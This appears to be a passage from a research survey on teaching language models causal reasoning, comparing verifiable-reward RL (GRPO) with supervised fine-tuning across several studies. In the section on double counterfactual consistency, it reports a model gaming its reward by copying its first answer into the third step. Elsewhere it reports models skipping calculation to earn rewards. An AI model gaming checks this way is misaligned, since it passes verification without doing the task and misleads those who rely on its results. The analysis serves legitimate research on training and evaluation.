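In an earlier paper, *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) set out to teach causal rules through many tiny examples without worked solutions. One rule is transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. This assumes that effects do not cancel by coincidence. Each example states some causal arrows, asks whether one variable causes another, and gives the answer as "Yes" or "No". The second rule is d-separation, the general test for whether a set of variables blocks every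 path between two others.

A very small model, with 67 million parameters, was trained from scratch on 175,000 examples about chains of three to six variables. The hardest test of transitivity combined longer chains, shuffled sentences and randomly reversed arrows. On this test's nine-variable chains, a model trained only on straight chains got 61% right. Adding chains with reversed arrows to the training data raised this to 76%, compared with 90% for GPT-4. As with UniCo, variety in the training data made a large difference.

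The examples also helped an existing model. Fine-tuning on transitivity raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's F1 score on Corr2Cause from 0.18 to 0.37, above GPT-4's 0.29. Fine-tuning on d-separation raised it only to 0.20, although working out a graph from correlations depends on that rule.

Deshmukh and Gupta (2026), in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, had less success with Gemma 270M, a model with 270 million parameters. After fine-tuning on 50,000 transitivity examples, it answered "Yes" to every question in the main tests. A second copy, trained on d-separation, nearly always answered "No". To prevent this, they added a penalty to the training loss. A program reads the graph, works out the correct answer, and adds

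−λ log P(correct answer)

where λ grows from 0.05 to 0.30 during training. Ordinary fine-tuning already minimises −log P(correct answer), however, so the penalty adds no information about causal structure. It can only give the answer more weight.

With the penalty, the transitivity model's answers varied again, but its average accuracy was 70.4%, against 70.1% for the untrained model. Always answering "No" would have scored 72.3%. The largest reported gain was on branching graphs, from 2.0% to 97.9%. On that test, about 98% of the correct answers were "No", and the model answered "Yes" to 17 of 10,000 questions.

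## Verifiable rewards for causal questions

Someone has to write a worked solution, and the writer's mistakes end up in the training data. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this, because the model writes its own solutions and a program checks only the final answers.

### How a program finds the right answer

Most real causal questions have no known answer to compare with. A program can compute the answer if the question describes an invented world completely, with every arrow and probability. The data set of Lu and colleagues, RLCausal, consists of such worlds, each with ten yes-or-no variables, v0 to v9. Part of one world's graph is v4 → v8, v4 → v9, v4 → v3 and v9 → v3, with these probabilities:

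| | v4 = 0 | v4 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this value of v4 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Probability that v8 = 0 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Probability that v9 = 1 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Probability that v3 = 1, if v9 = 0 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Probability that v3 = 1, if v9 = 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The solver uses variable elimination, which removes the other variables one at a time by averaging over their values. To find the probability that v3 = 1, it can start by removing v9:

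if v4 = 0: 0.95 × 0.54 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.528

if v4 = 1: 0.42 × 0.39 + 0.58 × 0.23 = 0.297

It then averages over v4, with weights that depend on the question. If someone observes v8 = 0, v4 is 1 with probability 0.945, so the answer is 0.055 × 0.528 + 0.945 × 0.297 = 0.31. If someone sets v8 to 0, the probabilities for v4 don't change, so the answer is 0.51 × 0.528 + 0.49 × 0.297 = 0.41.

For counterfactual questions, the solver builds a twin network, which is the actual world plus a copy of it. Each copied variable shares its hidden noise with the original but takes its inputs from the other copies. The solver applies the observation to the originals and the intervention to the copies, and reads the answer off a copy. This turns the counterfactual question into an observational one about a graph with twice as many variables. In the earlier example of a short program, the hidden number r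 would be the shared noise. Observing an output of 23 in the actual world fixes r at 3 in both worlds.

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) writes each causal model as a Python program and runs it. For a counterfactual question, its checker tries combinations of hidden values, up to a fixed limit, and keeps those that reproduce the observation. It then reruns the program with the intervention, using each remaining combination, and accepts any resulting outcome. When the short program could have returned either 6 or 1, this checker would accept an answer that gives only 6, while Vashishtha and colleagues give full marks only to an answer that lists both.

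None of these checks tests whether the causal model matches the real world. Suppose the arrow between v4 and v8 really ran the other way, with the same overall probabilities. Setting v8 to 0 would then give 0.31, but the program would still reward an answer of 0.41.

The checks don't test the reasoning either. One of Lu and colleagues' sample questions asks for the distribution of v6 after someone sets v8 to 1. The probability that v6 = 1 is 0.4860 if someone sets v8 to 1 and 0.4857 if they only observe that it is 1. Both round to 0.49, so a model that confuses the two earns the full reward. Their sample counterfactual question asks about v3, given that v6 was 0 and someone then set v8 to 1. But v8 has no influence on v3, so the intervention doesn't change the answer, and the question is causally naive in Dai and colleagues' sense.

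### How GRPO uses the reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each attempt against the others at the same question by giving it an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

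| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect. The advantages are all zero if every attempt succeeds or if every attempt fails, and the second case is the cold-start problem again. Larger groups make total failure less common. A model that gets a question right 5% of the time fails every attempt in 66% of groups of 8, but in only 19% of groups of 32. Lu and colleagues used groups of 32.

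The form of the answer also affects how well the reward separates reasoning from guessing. Suppose two of the eight attempts reason correctly and the other six guess. On a numerical question, the guesses nearly always fail, so the advantages are the +1.73 and −0.58 above, and only sound reasoning is rewarded. On a yes-or-no question, about three of the guesses are right as well. Each of the five right attempts, including the lucky guesses, then gets +0.77, and each wrong one gets −1.29. Guesses still average −0.26, but the gap between reasoning and guessing is less than half as large as on the numerical question.

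The contrast is greater when the model can only guess. Eight guesses at a yes-or-no question are almost never all right or all wrong, so training on nearly every question changes the model in a direction determined by chance.

Language models can still guess some numerical answers, because those answers appear in the question. For example, if v8 is the only direct cause of v2, the effect of setting v8 on v2 is an entry in the probability table. Astorga and colleagues make guessing harder by requiring the value of every variable in the causal model. For counterfactual questions, they also require the hidden values that the question left out.

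### The RLCausal experiments

Lu and colleagues ask for a probability distribution, such as [0.59, 0.41], and use this reward:

reward = 0.8 × (answer is correct) + 0.2 × (format is correct)

The error of an answer is its total variation distance from the true distribution, half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, the distance between [0.59, 0.41] and [0.56, 0.44] is 0.03. During training, an answer counts as correct only if the distance is below 0.01 after rounding both distributions to two decimals, which in practice means an exact match. In the tests, a distance of exactly 0.01 also counts as correct. Half of the format score is for an answer that the program can extract, and half is for a list of the right length.

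Under GRPO, the format score can produce large advantages even when every answer is wrong. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong, but six have the right format and two have no readable answer. The six get a reward of 0.2 each and the two get 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the six get advantages of +0.58 and the two get −1.73, as large as if the attempts had differed in correctness. From these attempts, the model would learn to format its answers but nothing about causes.

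Every question involves at most one observation and one intervention. For each level of the ladder, Lu and colleagues generated 8,000 training questions from 80 causal models and 8,000 test questions from 200 others. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 32B) on one level at a time. For comparison, they also trained models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the answers alone.

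Their main results leave out test questions where the observation or intervention makes no difference after rounding. The untrained models in this table were asked to reason before answering.

| Level and model | Untrained | SFT on answers | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention, 3B | 16.5% | 56.4% | 50.0% |
| Intervention, 7B | 51.0% | 58.2% | 90.4% |
| Intervention, 32B | 89.4% | 69.8% | 97.4% |
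| Association, 3B | 7.2% | 36.0% | 26.3% |
| Association, 7B | 18.6% | 40.4% | 57.4% |
| Association, 32B | 58.7% | 48.0% | 78.0% |
| Counterfactual, 3B | 3.7% | 10.7% | 7.0% |
| Counterfactual, 7B | 7.3% | 15.3% | 13.6% |
| Counterfactual, 32B | 11.0% | 18.1% | 16.4% |

RLVR clearly outperformed SFT on intervention and association questions with the two larger models. SFT did better with the 3B model. It also did better on counterfactual questions, though by less than 2 points for the larger models. RLVR's advantage came from questions that need real calculation. Both methods brought the 7B model above 99% on intervention questions where one or two variables matter. When three or four matter, RLVR reached 91.6% and SFT only 13.1%.

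The skill also carried over between levels. After RLVR on association questions, the 7B model got 87.5% of intervention questions right, almost as many as after training on intervention questions. After SFT on association questions, it got 60.7%. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. After training on intervention questions, the model got 39.7% of association questions right with RLVR and 34.7% with SFT, since intervention questions give no practice in revising probabilities after an observation.

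This comparison mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of writing out reasoning, which only the RLVR models did. Without fine-tuning, the 32B model asked to reason already beat the fine-tuned one that answered directly, on both intervention and association. Lu and colleagues therefore also trained the 7B model on its own correct solutions, sampling 32 attempts at each training question and keeping those with the right answer. This version scored 75.8% on intervention, about midway between SFT on answers and RLVR. On association it scored 40.4%, the same as SFT on answers, although Lu and colleagues describe it as slightly better.

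They conclude that RLVR benefits from training on reasoning and from using new attempts by the model as it improves. The amount of data may also have contributed, because the 7B model made about 1.9 million attempts during RLVR, 7.5 times as many as it made for the collection of correct solutions.

### Why counterfactual training failed

Lu and colleagues read a sample of the models' solutions to counterfactual questions from before and after training, and found no attempt to build a twin network or infer the hidden noise. Explaining the twin network in the prompt didn't help. They attribute the poor results to the models' low initial success rate.

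However, rewards were not scarce in training. On the full set of counterfactual test questions, the untrained 32B model already scored 61.8%, and RLVR raised this to 73.3%. The low scores in the table are for the 712 of 8,000 questions that remained after filtering, but the training questions were not filtered. If they resembled the test questions, the model could earn most of the reward without doing a full counterfactual calculation. Training on counterfactual questions also prepared models no better for the 712 questions than training on association questions, after which the 32B model scored 18.1%.

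The models did much better on 790 counterfactual questions from CLadder with three or four variables and fixed rules instead of probabilities. RLVR raised the 7B model's accuracy from 67.5% to 84.9% and the 32B model's from 99.0% to 99.7%. The failure therefore concerns inferring uncertain hidden states and then averaging over them, not counterfactual questions in general.

### Why the smallest model stopped reasoning

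The 3B model usually tried to calculate its answers before training, but after RLVR it mostly stated an answer with no calculation. On association questions, the share of solutions that didn't average over any variables rose from 19% to 83%.

One solution by the untrained model shows why. The question was how setting v8 to 1 affects v2, whose only direct cause is v8. The model could have earned the full reward by copying the answer, [0.97, 0.03], from the probability table. Instead, it treated the intervention as an observation, considered only one value of v4, used an invalid formula and made an arithmetic error. It ended with 0.33 and 0.31, which don't add up to 1.

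The same pattern shows up in the averages. On the unfiltered association questions, the untrained 3B model scored 16.9% when asked to reason and 24.3% when asked to answer directly. In a group of attempts at one question, those that skip the calculation will therefore tend to have higher advantages, so GRPO makes skipping more common. Skipping works well on easy questions but can't solve hard ones. After RLVR, the 3B model got 89.8% of the simplest intervention questions right and 8.6% of the medium ones. Training it four times as long raised its overall intervention score by only 2 points.

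### What changed in the larger models

A language model can average over variables by brute force, using one large sum over every combination of values, or it can average over one or two variables at a time, as variable elimination does. In a chain of ten yes-or-no variables, finding the probability of the last one takes a sum of 512 terms by brute force, but nine sums of two terms each if the model works along the chain.

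Lu and colleagues had another language model, o4-mini, classify 80 solutions per level. RLVR moved the larger models towards the stepwise method, especially on difficult questions. On association questions with at least seven relevant variables, the 7B model used it in 11% of solutions before training and 68% after, while brute force fell from 63% to 1%. The model already used the stepwise method in some of its attempts without having been taught it, and those attempts presumably led to the right answer more often.

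The evidence on reasoning errors is less uniform. For the 7B model, the share of solutions with a mistake in the derivation, such as assuming that two variables are independent when they aren't, fell from 40% to 16% on intervention questions and from 68% to 50% on association questions. The 32B model's rates barely changed, staying at 5% on intervention and going from 29% to 28% on association, although Lu and colleagues describe the reduction as a general effect of RLVR. The 32B model's accuracy on association still rose by 19 points, so most of that gain must have come from something else, such as the change of method or fewer mistakes in copying numbers.

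The classifications are also uncertain. One of the researchers checked 30 of o4-mini's verdicts on derivation errors and agreed with 25. Arithmetic errors fell only slightly, and solutions that contained them often still earned the reward because rounding to two decimals hid the mistake.

### Raising the difficulty during training

Lu and colleagues found that skipping questions during training that the model got right or wrong fewer than about three times in 32 attempts gave no significant improvement over plain GRPO. The choice of questions should matter if a model learns most from those it can sometimes answer.

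Astorga and colleagues instead made the causal models larger as training went on. They had GPT-5 write a program with one variable and then add variables one at a time, up to ten. Automatic checks rejected any program that failed to run or contained a causal loop. Adding variables gradually makes large causal models feasible. When GPT-5 had to write a connected 20-variable model all at once, it succeeded in 50 of 100 trials, and Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 5. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so general knowledge didn't help.

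The training was simpler than GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B attempted each question, the checker discarded the wrong solutions, and the model trained on the rest. Wrong attempts therefore had no direct effect. Astorga and colleagues compared four schedules, each with 64,800 questions:

- **Rising difficulty:** the model trains on questions with two variables, and the improved model then attempts those with four, then six, then eight.
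- **All at once:** the original model attempts questions of every size, and then trains on its correct solutions from small to large.
- **Easy only:** every question has two variables.
- **Hard only:** every question has eight variables.

Rising difficulty worked best, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order. The schedules started with the same number of questions but probably yielded different numbers of correct solutions. The untrained 7B model solved about 62% of questions with two variables and 10% of those with eight. For the smaller 3B model, the hard-only schedule must have discarded most of the attempts. Rising difficulty may have helped partly because the improved model produces more usable solutions to questions with more variables.

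With the best schedule and more questions, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 14.7% to 39.2% on new programs with meaningless names, and from 18.3% to 31.1% on programs about medicine. GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% and 60.9% on the same tests, respectively. The 44.7% is surprisingly low for a model that got 94.7% on CLadder, so the strict scoring or the settings may account for part of the difficulty.

The results by question type are also odd. On the meaningless programs, the trained model got 43.5% of counterfactual questions right but only 34.9% of intervention questions. Counterfactual questions should be harder, because they require the same steps as intervention questions plus abduction, which means inferring the hidden values. But the questions here often state some of those values, which may have left little to infer.

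The form of the training questions had a large effect. Astorga and colleagues tested versions of the 3B model on medical causal models described in ordinary language. Averaged over causal models of all sizes, the untrained version scored 12.3%, the version trained on descriptions of meaningless worlds scored 19.4%, and the version trained on the equivalent programs scored 30.9%. Training on programs and then on descriptions gave 34.4%, but used twice as many training questions.

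Variety in the causal rules seems to matter too. On counterfactual questions from four outside sources, the model trained on GPT-5's programs averaged 18.2%, compared with 10.8% without training. Training on random graphs where every variable followed the same simple logical rule gave only 11% to 12%. Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from programs it had written itself as from GPT-5's.

Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that a model could earn their reward through templates or other shortcuts, and that right answers don't prove it has learned the causal mechanisms. This fits the evidence better than their argument elsewhere that a model must reason counterfactually to earn the reward, since their checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning.

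### A reward that needs no answer key

Lin and colleagues propose double counterfactual consistency, a reward for questions whose right answer nobody has computed. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. It earns the reward if its first and third answers match.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's Phi-4 model calculated that 25 were OLED. It then added a hypothetical promotion that sold five more smart TVs without changing the total, which left 20 OLED sets. When it removed the promotion, it got 25 again.

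In another example, Phi-4 calculated that a tube contained 14 bouncy balls if a child had 62 toys in total. It then raised the total to 70 and got 22. To undo this, it put the total back to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, so it got 16 instead of the original 14, which revealed the error.

Lin and colleagues used the check to improve answers in two ways. They resampled a model's response until the first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. They also used agreement as the reward in GRPO, with 32 attempts per question. They trained on batches of the test questions, which is possible because the reward doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

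Both methods helped most models on school maths problems with an added condition or irrelevant detail, and training helped slightly more than resampling. Qwen models were an exception on the problems with irrelevant details, apparently because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual reasoning. Resampling without those examples improved their scores. On questions about short programs with a counterfactual change, Llama models improved but the others got worse. On the original maths problems, the methods gave little or no gain over showing the model two examples.

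Agreement between the first and third answers is much weaker evidence than a correct answer, because a model that makes the same mistake in both still earns the reward. Lin and colleagues argue that the check also tests the middle answer because the third depends on it, but that isn't true in the television example. Cancelling the promotion restores the original numbers, so Phi-4 could have answered 17 in the middle and still returned to 25.

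Lin and colleagues themselves warn of a simpler shortcut. The model writes all three answers in one text, so it can copy the first into the third. They recommend stopping training early. Generating the three steps separately takes more compute but is safer, because the model can't see its first answer when it writes the third.

To study the problem, they trained Llama 3.2 3B for longer than they normally would. One question was about Randolph, who is 55 and five years older than Sydney. He reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than her, and otherwise the answer is 0. The model treated 55 as at least 63 and answered 55. It then changed the rule so that Randolph would give a random number if the condition failed, and answered that his age could not be determined. In the last step, it restated the new rule instead of undoing the change. It wrote that the rule required a random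 number but still answered 55, which matched its first answer and earned the full reward.

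## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (RL) beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on intervention and association questions once the model was large enough. This fits a popular view that SFT memorises while RL generalises. Memorising here means learning rules that work only for the training questions, whether or not the model stores their text word for word. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), the source of the phrase, compared the two methods on synthetic tasks, including visual navigation. When the rules or images differed from those in training, the RL models adapted and the SFT models struggled. The study also found that the models still needed some SFT before RL so that they would answer in a stable format.

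### Training on one kind of program

Vashishtha and colleagues tested the claim on counterfactual questions about short programs, like the earlier one with the hidden number r. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 5,500 questions about programs with if–else branches. For SFT, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted each question up to eight times, stopping when it got the right answer, and the Qwen models trained on its solutions. For RL, the Qwen models trained with GRPO, with no SFT beforehand. Each model made 24 attempts at each question, and an attempt earned the reward only if its list of possible outputs matched the answer key exactly.

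The table shows how often each model found the complete correct answer on new programs. The last three columns cover kinds of program that were missing from training.

| Model | If–else (trained) | Longer if–else | Three hidden values | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 5.3% | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| 1.5B, SFT | 44.4% | 32.0% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| 1.5B, RL | 20.2% | 39.6% | 25.2% | 4.2% |
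| 3B, untrained | 11.8% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 2.7% |
| 3B, SFT | 53.2% | 34.7% | 21.6% | 2.2% |
| 3B, RL | 55.2% | 39.3% | 35.9% | 10.5% |
| 7B, untrained | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| 7B, SFT | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| 7B, RL | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |
| 32B teacher | 69.1% | 77.9% | 47.9% | 63.1% |

RL did better than SFT on every unfamiliar kind of program and at every model size. With three hidden values, the 7B model trained with RL scored close to the 37.0% of Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times its size that had not been given this training.

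However, the table doesn't support the stronger claim that SFT fails whenever the causal structure changes. SFT improved the results for three hidden values at all three model sizes and nearly tripled the smallest model's score. It lowered accuracy only on while loops, by 0.5 points for the 3B model and 1.2 for the 7B model. With 480 test questions, differences that small could be chance.

RL's success on while loops is also modest, since 8.1% is about 39 questions out of 480. One sample program shows why they are hard. It runs a loop x times, with a counter that starts at 0. Each pass adds an unknown number r plus the counter to one total and twice the counter to another, then subtracts 5 from the first total if it is the larger. After the loop, the program adds the two totals, divides by 5 and rounds down. With x = 10, the output was 36. Algebra narrows r to a whole number from 5 to 9,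 but the solver still has to run the loop for each candidate to see how often the program subtracts 5. Only r = 9 fits, so the output for x = 8 would have been 23.

The questions about three hidden values have a different problem. The sample question gives no range for those values. Its program returned 3,640 for an input of 16, which fits hidden values of 10, 10 and 13 but also fits 19, 5 and 17. For an input of 18, the first set gives 3,920 and the second gives 3,848. The complete list of possible answers therefore depends on a range the solver has to guess.

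Vashishtha and colleagues also tested the models on word problems such as the catering question with the hidden fee. RL on programs alone improved accuracy at all three model sizes, with larger gains for larger models, while SFT made the models worse. These results are the study's best evidence for RL, because the word problems share almost nothing with the training questions except the steps of counterfactual reasoning.

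On the trained kind of program, SFT did much better than RL for the 1.5B model, probably because of the cold-start problem. If the untrained model solved the training questions as rarely as the test questions, at least 27% of its groups of 24 attempts would contain no correct answer, compared with about 3% for the 7B model. SFT avoids this because the teacher supplies the solutions. Vashishtha and colleagues didn't try SFT followed by RL, which might have combined the strengths of both.

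### Whether the models learned to reason backwards

To find out what the models had learned, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate their solutions from 1 to 5 for planning and for execution. A solution got 5 for planning if it worked backwards from the observed output to the hidden value with an equation, and then forwards to the new output. It got 1 if it had no such plan, for example if it just tried values from the start. The execution rating measured whether the calculations were correct.

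The SFT models' planning ratings fell sharply on unfamiliar programs. In the solutions the researchers read, these models listed possible values one by one, assumed an arbitrary value such as r = 3, or split the problem into more and more cases. The RL models had the highest planning ratings on all four tests. Their execution ratings dropped on while loops and on programs with three hidden values, so many of their remaining errors were in calculation.

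These ratings are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores. Trying every value is a valid form of abduction when there are only a few, and some trial and error is hard to avoid in the while-loop example. A low planning rating can therefore mean that a model used another sound method. The ratings also don't correspond closely to accuracy. o4-mini rated the untrained 7B model's planning higher than the untrained 32B model's on three of the four tests, but the 32B model was more accurate on all four.

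### RL after a supervised start

Chen and colleagues report an even larger advantage for RL. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a short round of SFT, then trained copies of it with five methods on 3,500 questions about treatment effects, direct and indirect effects, necessity and sufficiency. Besides SFT, DPO and GRPO, they tried KTO, which learns from good and bad solutions without pairing them, and PPO, an older RL method in which a second network estimates the expected reward.

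Their main test was CaLM, a collection of causal calculations. They also changed its questions in several ways, and the table includes three of the resulting tests: questions that require adjusting for a confounder, questions with two irrelevant facts added, and questions with two necessary facts removed.

| Training | CaLM | Confounding | Redundant facts | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short SFT only | 51.0% | 39.2% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
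| + DPO | 52.4% | 39.0% | 48.3% | 55.3% |
| + KTO | 57.4% | 38.2% | 51.3% | 56.6% |
| + more SFT | 70.2% | 53.9% | 66.3% | 54.4% |
| + PPO | 92.1% | 80.8% | 88.9% | 78.2% |
| + GRPO | 93.5% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 86.5% |

PPO and GRPO, which train on the model's new attempts, did far better than the other three methods on every test. Part of the gap was in a causal skill, choosing which variables to adjust for. In Chen and colleagues' breakdown of mistakes on CaLM, the SFT model got this wrong on about 19% of questions, compared with 3% for the GRPO model.

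Another test removed the line that names the quantity to calculate, such as "effect of treatment on the treated", and reworded the rest. The SFT model's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 39.5%, while the average for PPO and GRPO fell by only 3.2 points to 89.6%. The SFT model had apparently relied on the quantity's name to choose a formula.

But RL did not guarantee this robustness. Chen and colleagues trained one version with GRPO but without the reward for putting its reasoning in the required format. With the label removed, it scored 65.1%, compared with about 91% for the main GRPO model. They call its decline marginal, which is true on most tests but not this one. Another version, trained only on questions with meaningful variable names, scored 52.7%. Without nonsense names in the training data, RL lost most of its advantage on this test.

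The test with missing facts can't show whether a model recognises missing information, because every question in it was unsolvable. The models were instructed to answer "LACK_CONDITION" if a question couldn't be solved, so a model that always gave this answer would score 100%. The test would also need complete questions with the same prompt.

### What the CaLM scores measure

Chen and colleagues built their training questions by CaLM's method, so CaLM is a test on familiar kinds of questions. Part of the improvement comes from learning to match its answer key. The short round of SFT raised accuracy on questions about necessity from 1.4% to 78.8%, which is too large a jump to come mainly from causal understanding. Qwen3-235B, which had no such training, got exactly 0% on four of the seven question types, which suggests a problem with the form of its answers.

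The answer key can also be wrong, as in the traffic example from the first section. A CaLM question that Dai and colleagues reproduce has the same fault. The question is whether people with a high income would have been more likely to have a low job title if their income had been low. The probability of a low job title is 0.3018 for people with a high income and 0.6564 for people with a low income, so the change should be +0.3546, but the key gives −0.3546.

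OpenAI's o3 got 30.0% of questions of this type right, and the GRPO model got 90.0%. If the fault is common, some of that gap comes from training the GRPO model to reproduce it. Chen and colleagues' reworded test supports this suspicion. DeepSeek-R1 reworded the questions, and in the traffic example it changed "more likely to be high" to "reduced", which makes the answer key's "Yes" correct. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 8.2 points higher on the reworded questions than on the originals. This makes the comparison with commercial models unreliable, but it doesn't explain why GRPO beat SFT, since both trained on the same answers.

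The GRPO model improved less on causal tests from other sources. Training raised the 14B model's score from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, from 43.3% to 47.2% on CLEAR (a test about causal graphs), and from 80.3% to 80.5% on CausalProbe-E. Chen and colleagues don't give SFT results for these tests, so their study can't show which method generalises better to other causal questions. They did compare the methods on three maths tests, where SFT averaged 74.2% and GRPO 72.9%, against 72.7% before training.

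The size of the advantage on CaLM also depended on the model. GRPO beat SFT by 30 points with an 8B Llama model and 19 points with a 32B Qwen model, but by only 9 or 10 points with two 7B models. One of these, Mistral-7B, scored higher with SFT than with GRPO on the questions with redundant facts (42.1% against 36.3%).

### SFT on varied data

On causal tasks, the strongest evidence against the claim that RL generalises better than SFT comes from UniCo, the large and varied training set described earlier. SFT on UniCo raised Qwen3-4B's score on Vashishtha and colleagues' test from 59.3 to 76.7 and Qwen3-8B's from 60.1 to 80.4. These scores give partial credit for finding some of the possible outputs. The 7B model that Vashishtha and colleagues trained directly on programs like those in the test scored 75.8 with SFT and 81.7 with RL on the same measure.

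UniCo's programs draw yes-or-no variables from probability tables, while the test programs do arithmetic with a hidden whole number. A model that had only memorised UniCo's questions would gain little on this test. SFT can therefore teach skills that carry over to a different kind of counterfactual question.

But Dai and colleagues used only the if–else part of the test, leaving out while loops, several hidden values and the word problems, where RL had its clearest advantage over SFT. The Qwen3 models also scored much higher before training than Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 38.8. The result contradicts the claim that SFT memorises, but leaves open whether RL would have done even better.

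By contrast, Chen and colleagues' training data did not improve Qwen3-4B's score on this test when Dai and colleagues tried it. However, Dai and colleagues used both this data and UniCo only for SFT, whereas Chen and colleagues got their best results with GRPO. The comparison therefore shows that UniCo is better for SFT, but not that SFT on UniCo beats RL on Chen and colleagues' data. Dai and colleagues left RL on UniCo for future work.

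Studies outside causal reasoning have also challenged the claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's apparent memorisation to training prompts that always use the same instructions. On decision-making tasks, SFT with varied prompts and written reasoning matched or exceeded RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has an advantage in models that handle images and text, but tries to close the gap by filtering the data for SFT.

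### Why the studies disagree

| | Vashishtha and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-4B and 8B, Olmo-3-7B |
| Who wrote the SFT solutions | One 32B model | DeepSeek-R1, guided by a program's solution | Three models, 27B to 32B |
| Training questions | 5,500, all about if–else programs | 3,500, of seven types, in prose | 66,603, of 18 types, in three forms |
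| RL | GRPO from the start | PPO and GRPO after some SFT | None |
| Tests least like the training data | While loops, word problems | CLEAR, CausalProbe-E (RL only) | Corr2Cause, everyday reasoning (SFT only) |

The starting models differ so much that scores from different studies are hard to compare. On CLadder, Qwen3-4B without further training scored 71.2% in Dai and colleagues' tests, about the same as Chen and colleagues' 14B model after GRPO. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for relying on small or early models and for starting from models that had already been instruction-tuned. Vashishtha and colleagues' experiment has both features.

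Variety in the training data is probably the most important difference. Vashishtha and colleagues generated their questions from eight program templates, so an SFT model could do well by imitating a few solution patterns. SFT on one form of UniCo's questions also transferred only partly to the other two. Chen and colleagues' experiment with meaningful names shows that narrow data can hurt RL too.

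The SFT solutions in all three studies included reasoning, so this doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Whether the solutions include reasoning matters more for Lu and colleagues' main comparison, where the SFT models answered immediately.

The SFT model's losses on word problems may also be partly due to the training settings. Vashishtha and colleagues used a learning rate for SFT ten times as high as Dai and colleagues did. The learning rate controls how far each update changes the model's parameters, and large changes can damage existing skills.

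The amount of training differed even more. In Vashishtha and colleagues' experiment, RL ran for 1,500 updates of 16 questions each, with 24 attempts per question, or 576,000 attempts in total. If the 7B model's success rate rose from about 14% to 68% during training, between 80,000 and 390,000 of those attempts were correct. The SFT model was trained on one solution to each of 5,500 questions, and about 11% of those solutions were incomplete or wrong.

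Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared SFT with RL on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, varying the number and source of the solutions used for SFT. Giving SFT as many correct solutions as RL greatly improved its generalisation, and matching the total number of attempts, including failed ones, made it generalise as well as RL. A careful mixture of solutions from different sources also worked much better than solutions from a larger model alone. Combining this mixture with the larger budget of attempts made SFT generalise better than RL. The tasks were not causal, so the results can't settle whether RL generalises better on causal reasoning, but they offer a simple explanation for much of the gap that Vashishtha and colleagues found.

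### Using SFT first and RL second

Developers can combine the two methods, as Chen and colleagues did in their best models. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sequence to implied meaning. Suppose someone asks a friend whether a film was good, and the friend replies that the popcorn was excellent. If she had liked the film, she would probably have said so, which suggests that she didn't. This resembles abduction, because the listener infers a hidden intention from what the speaker said, but no program can compute the right answer.

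Park and colleagues therefore had the model write its own questions and answers and discard the half it was least confident about. For SFT, the model answered the remaining questions with instructions to consider what the speaker could have said instead, and was then trained on the successful solutions without those instructions in the prompt. They then applied GRPO, using the model to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer. This is a weaker check than a verifiable reward, as the model's judgments agreed with those of human reviewers on 80% of 100 examples.

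Most of the improvement came from SFT. Across three tests and three training runs, Qwen3-14B averaged 78.7% before training, 83.0% after SFT and 83.6% after GRPO. On the test of expressions that refer to something by association, GRPO slightly lowered the average. SFT also produced more of the gain in single runs with Gemma and GPT-OSS models.

The content of the solutions seems to have mattered too. Park and colleagues reran the whole process with general instructions to think about the speaker's meaning. On two of the tests, the 14B model scored 84.6% and 84.3% after both stages of this version, compared with 85.2% on both tests after SFT alone on the counterfactual solutions. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but they give no sign that RL made up for less useful solutions. Park and colleagues didn't test GRPO without SFT, or a longer round of SFT in place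 of GRPO, so the experiment can't show whether RL was needed.

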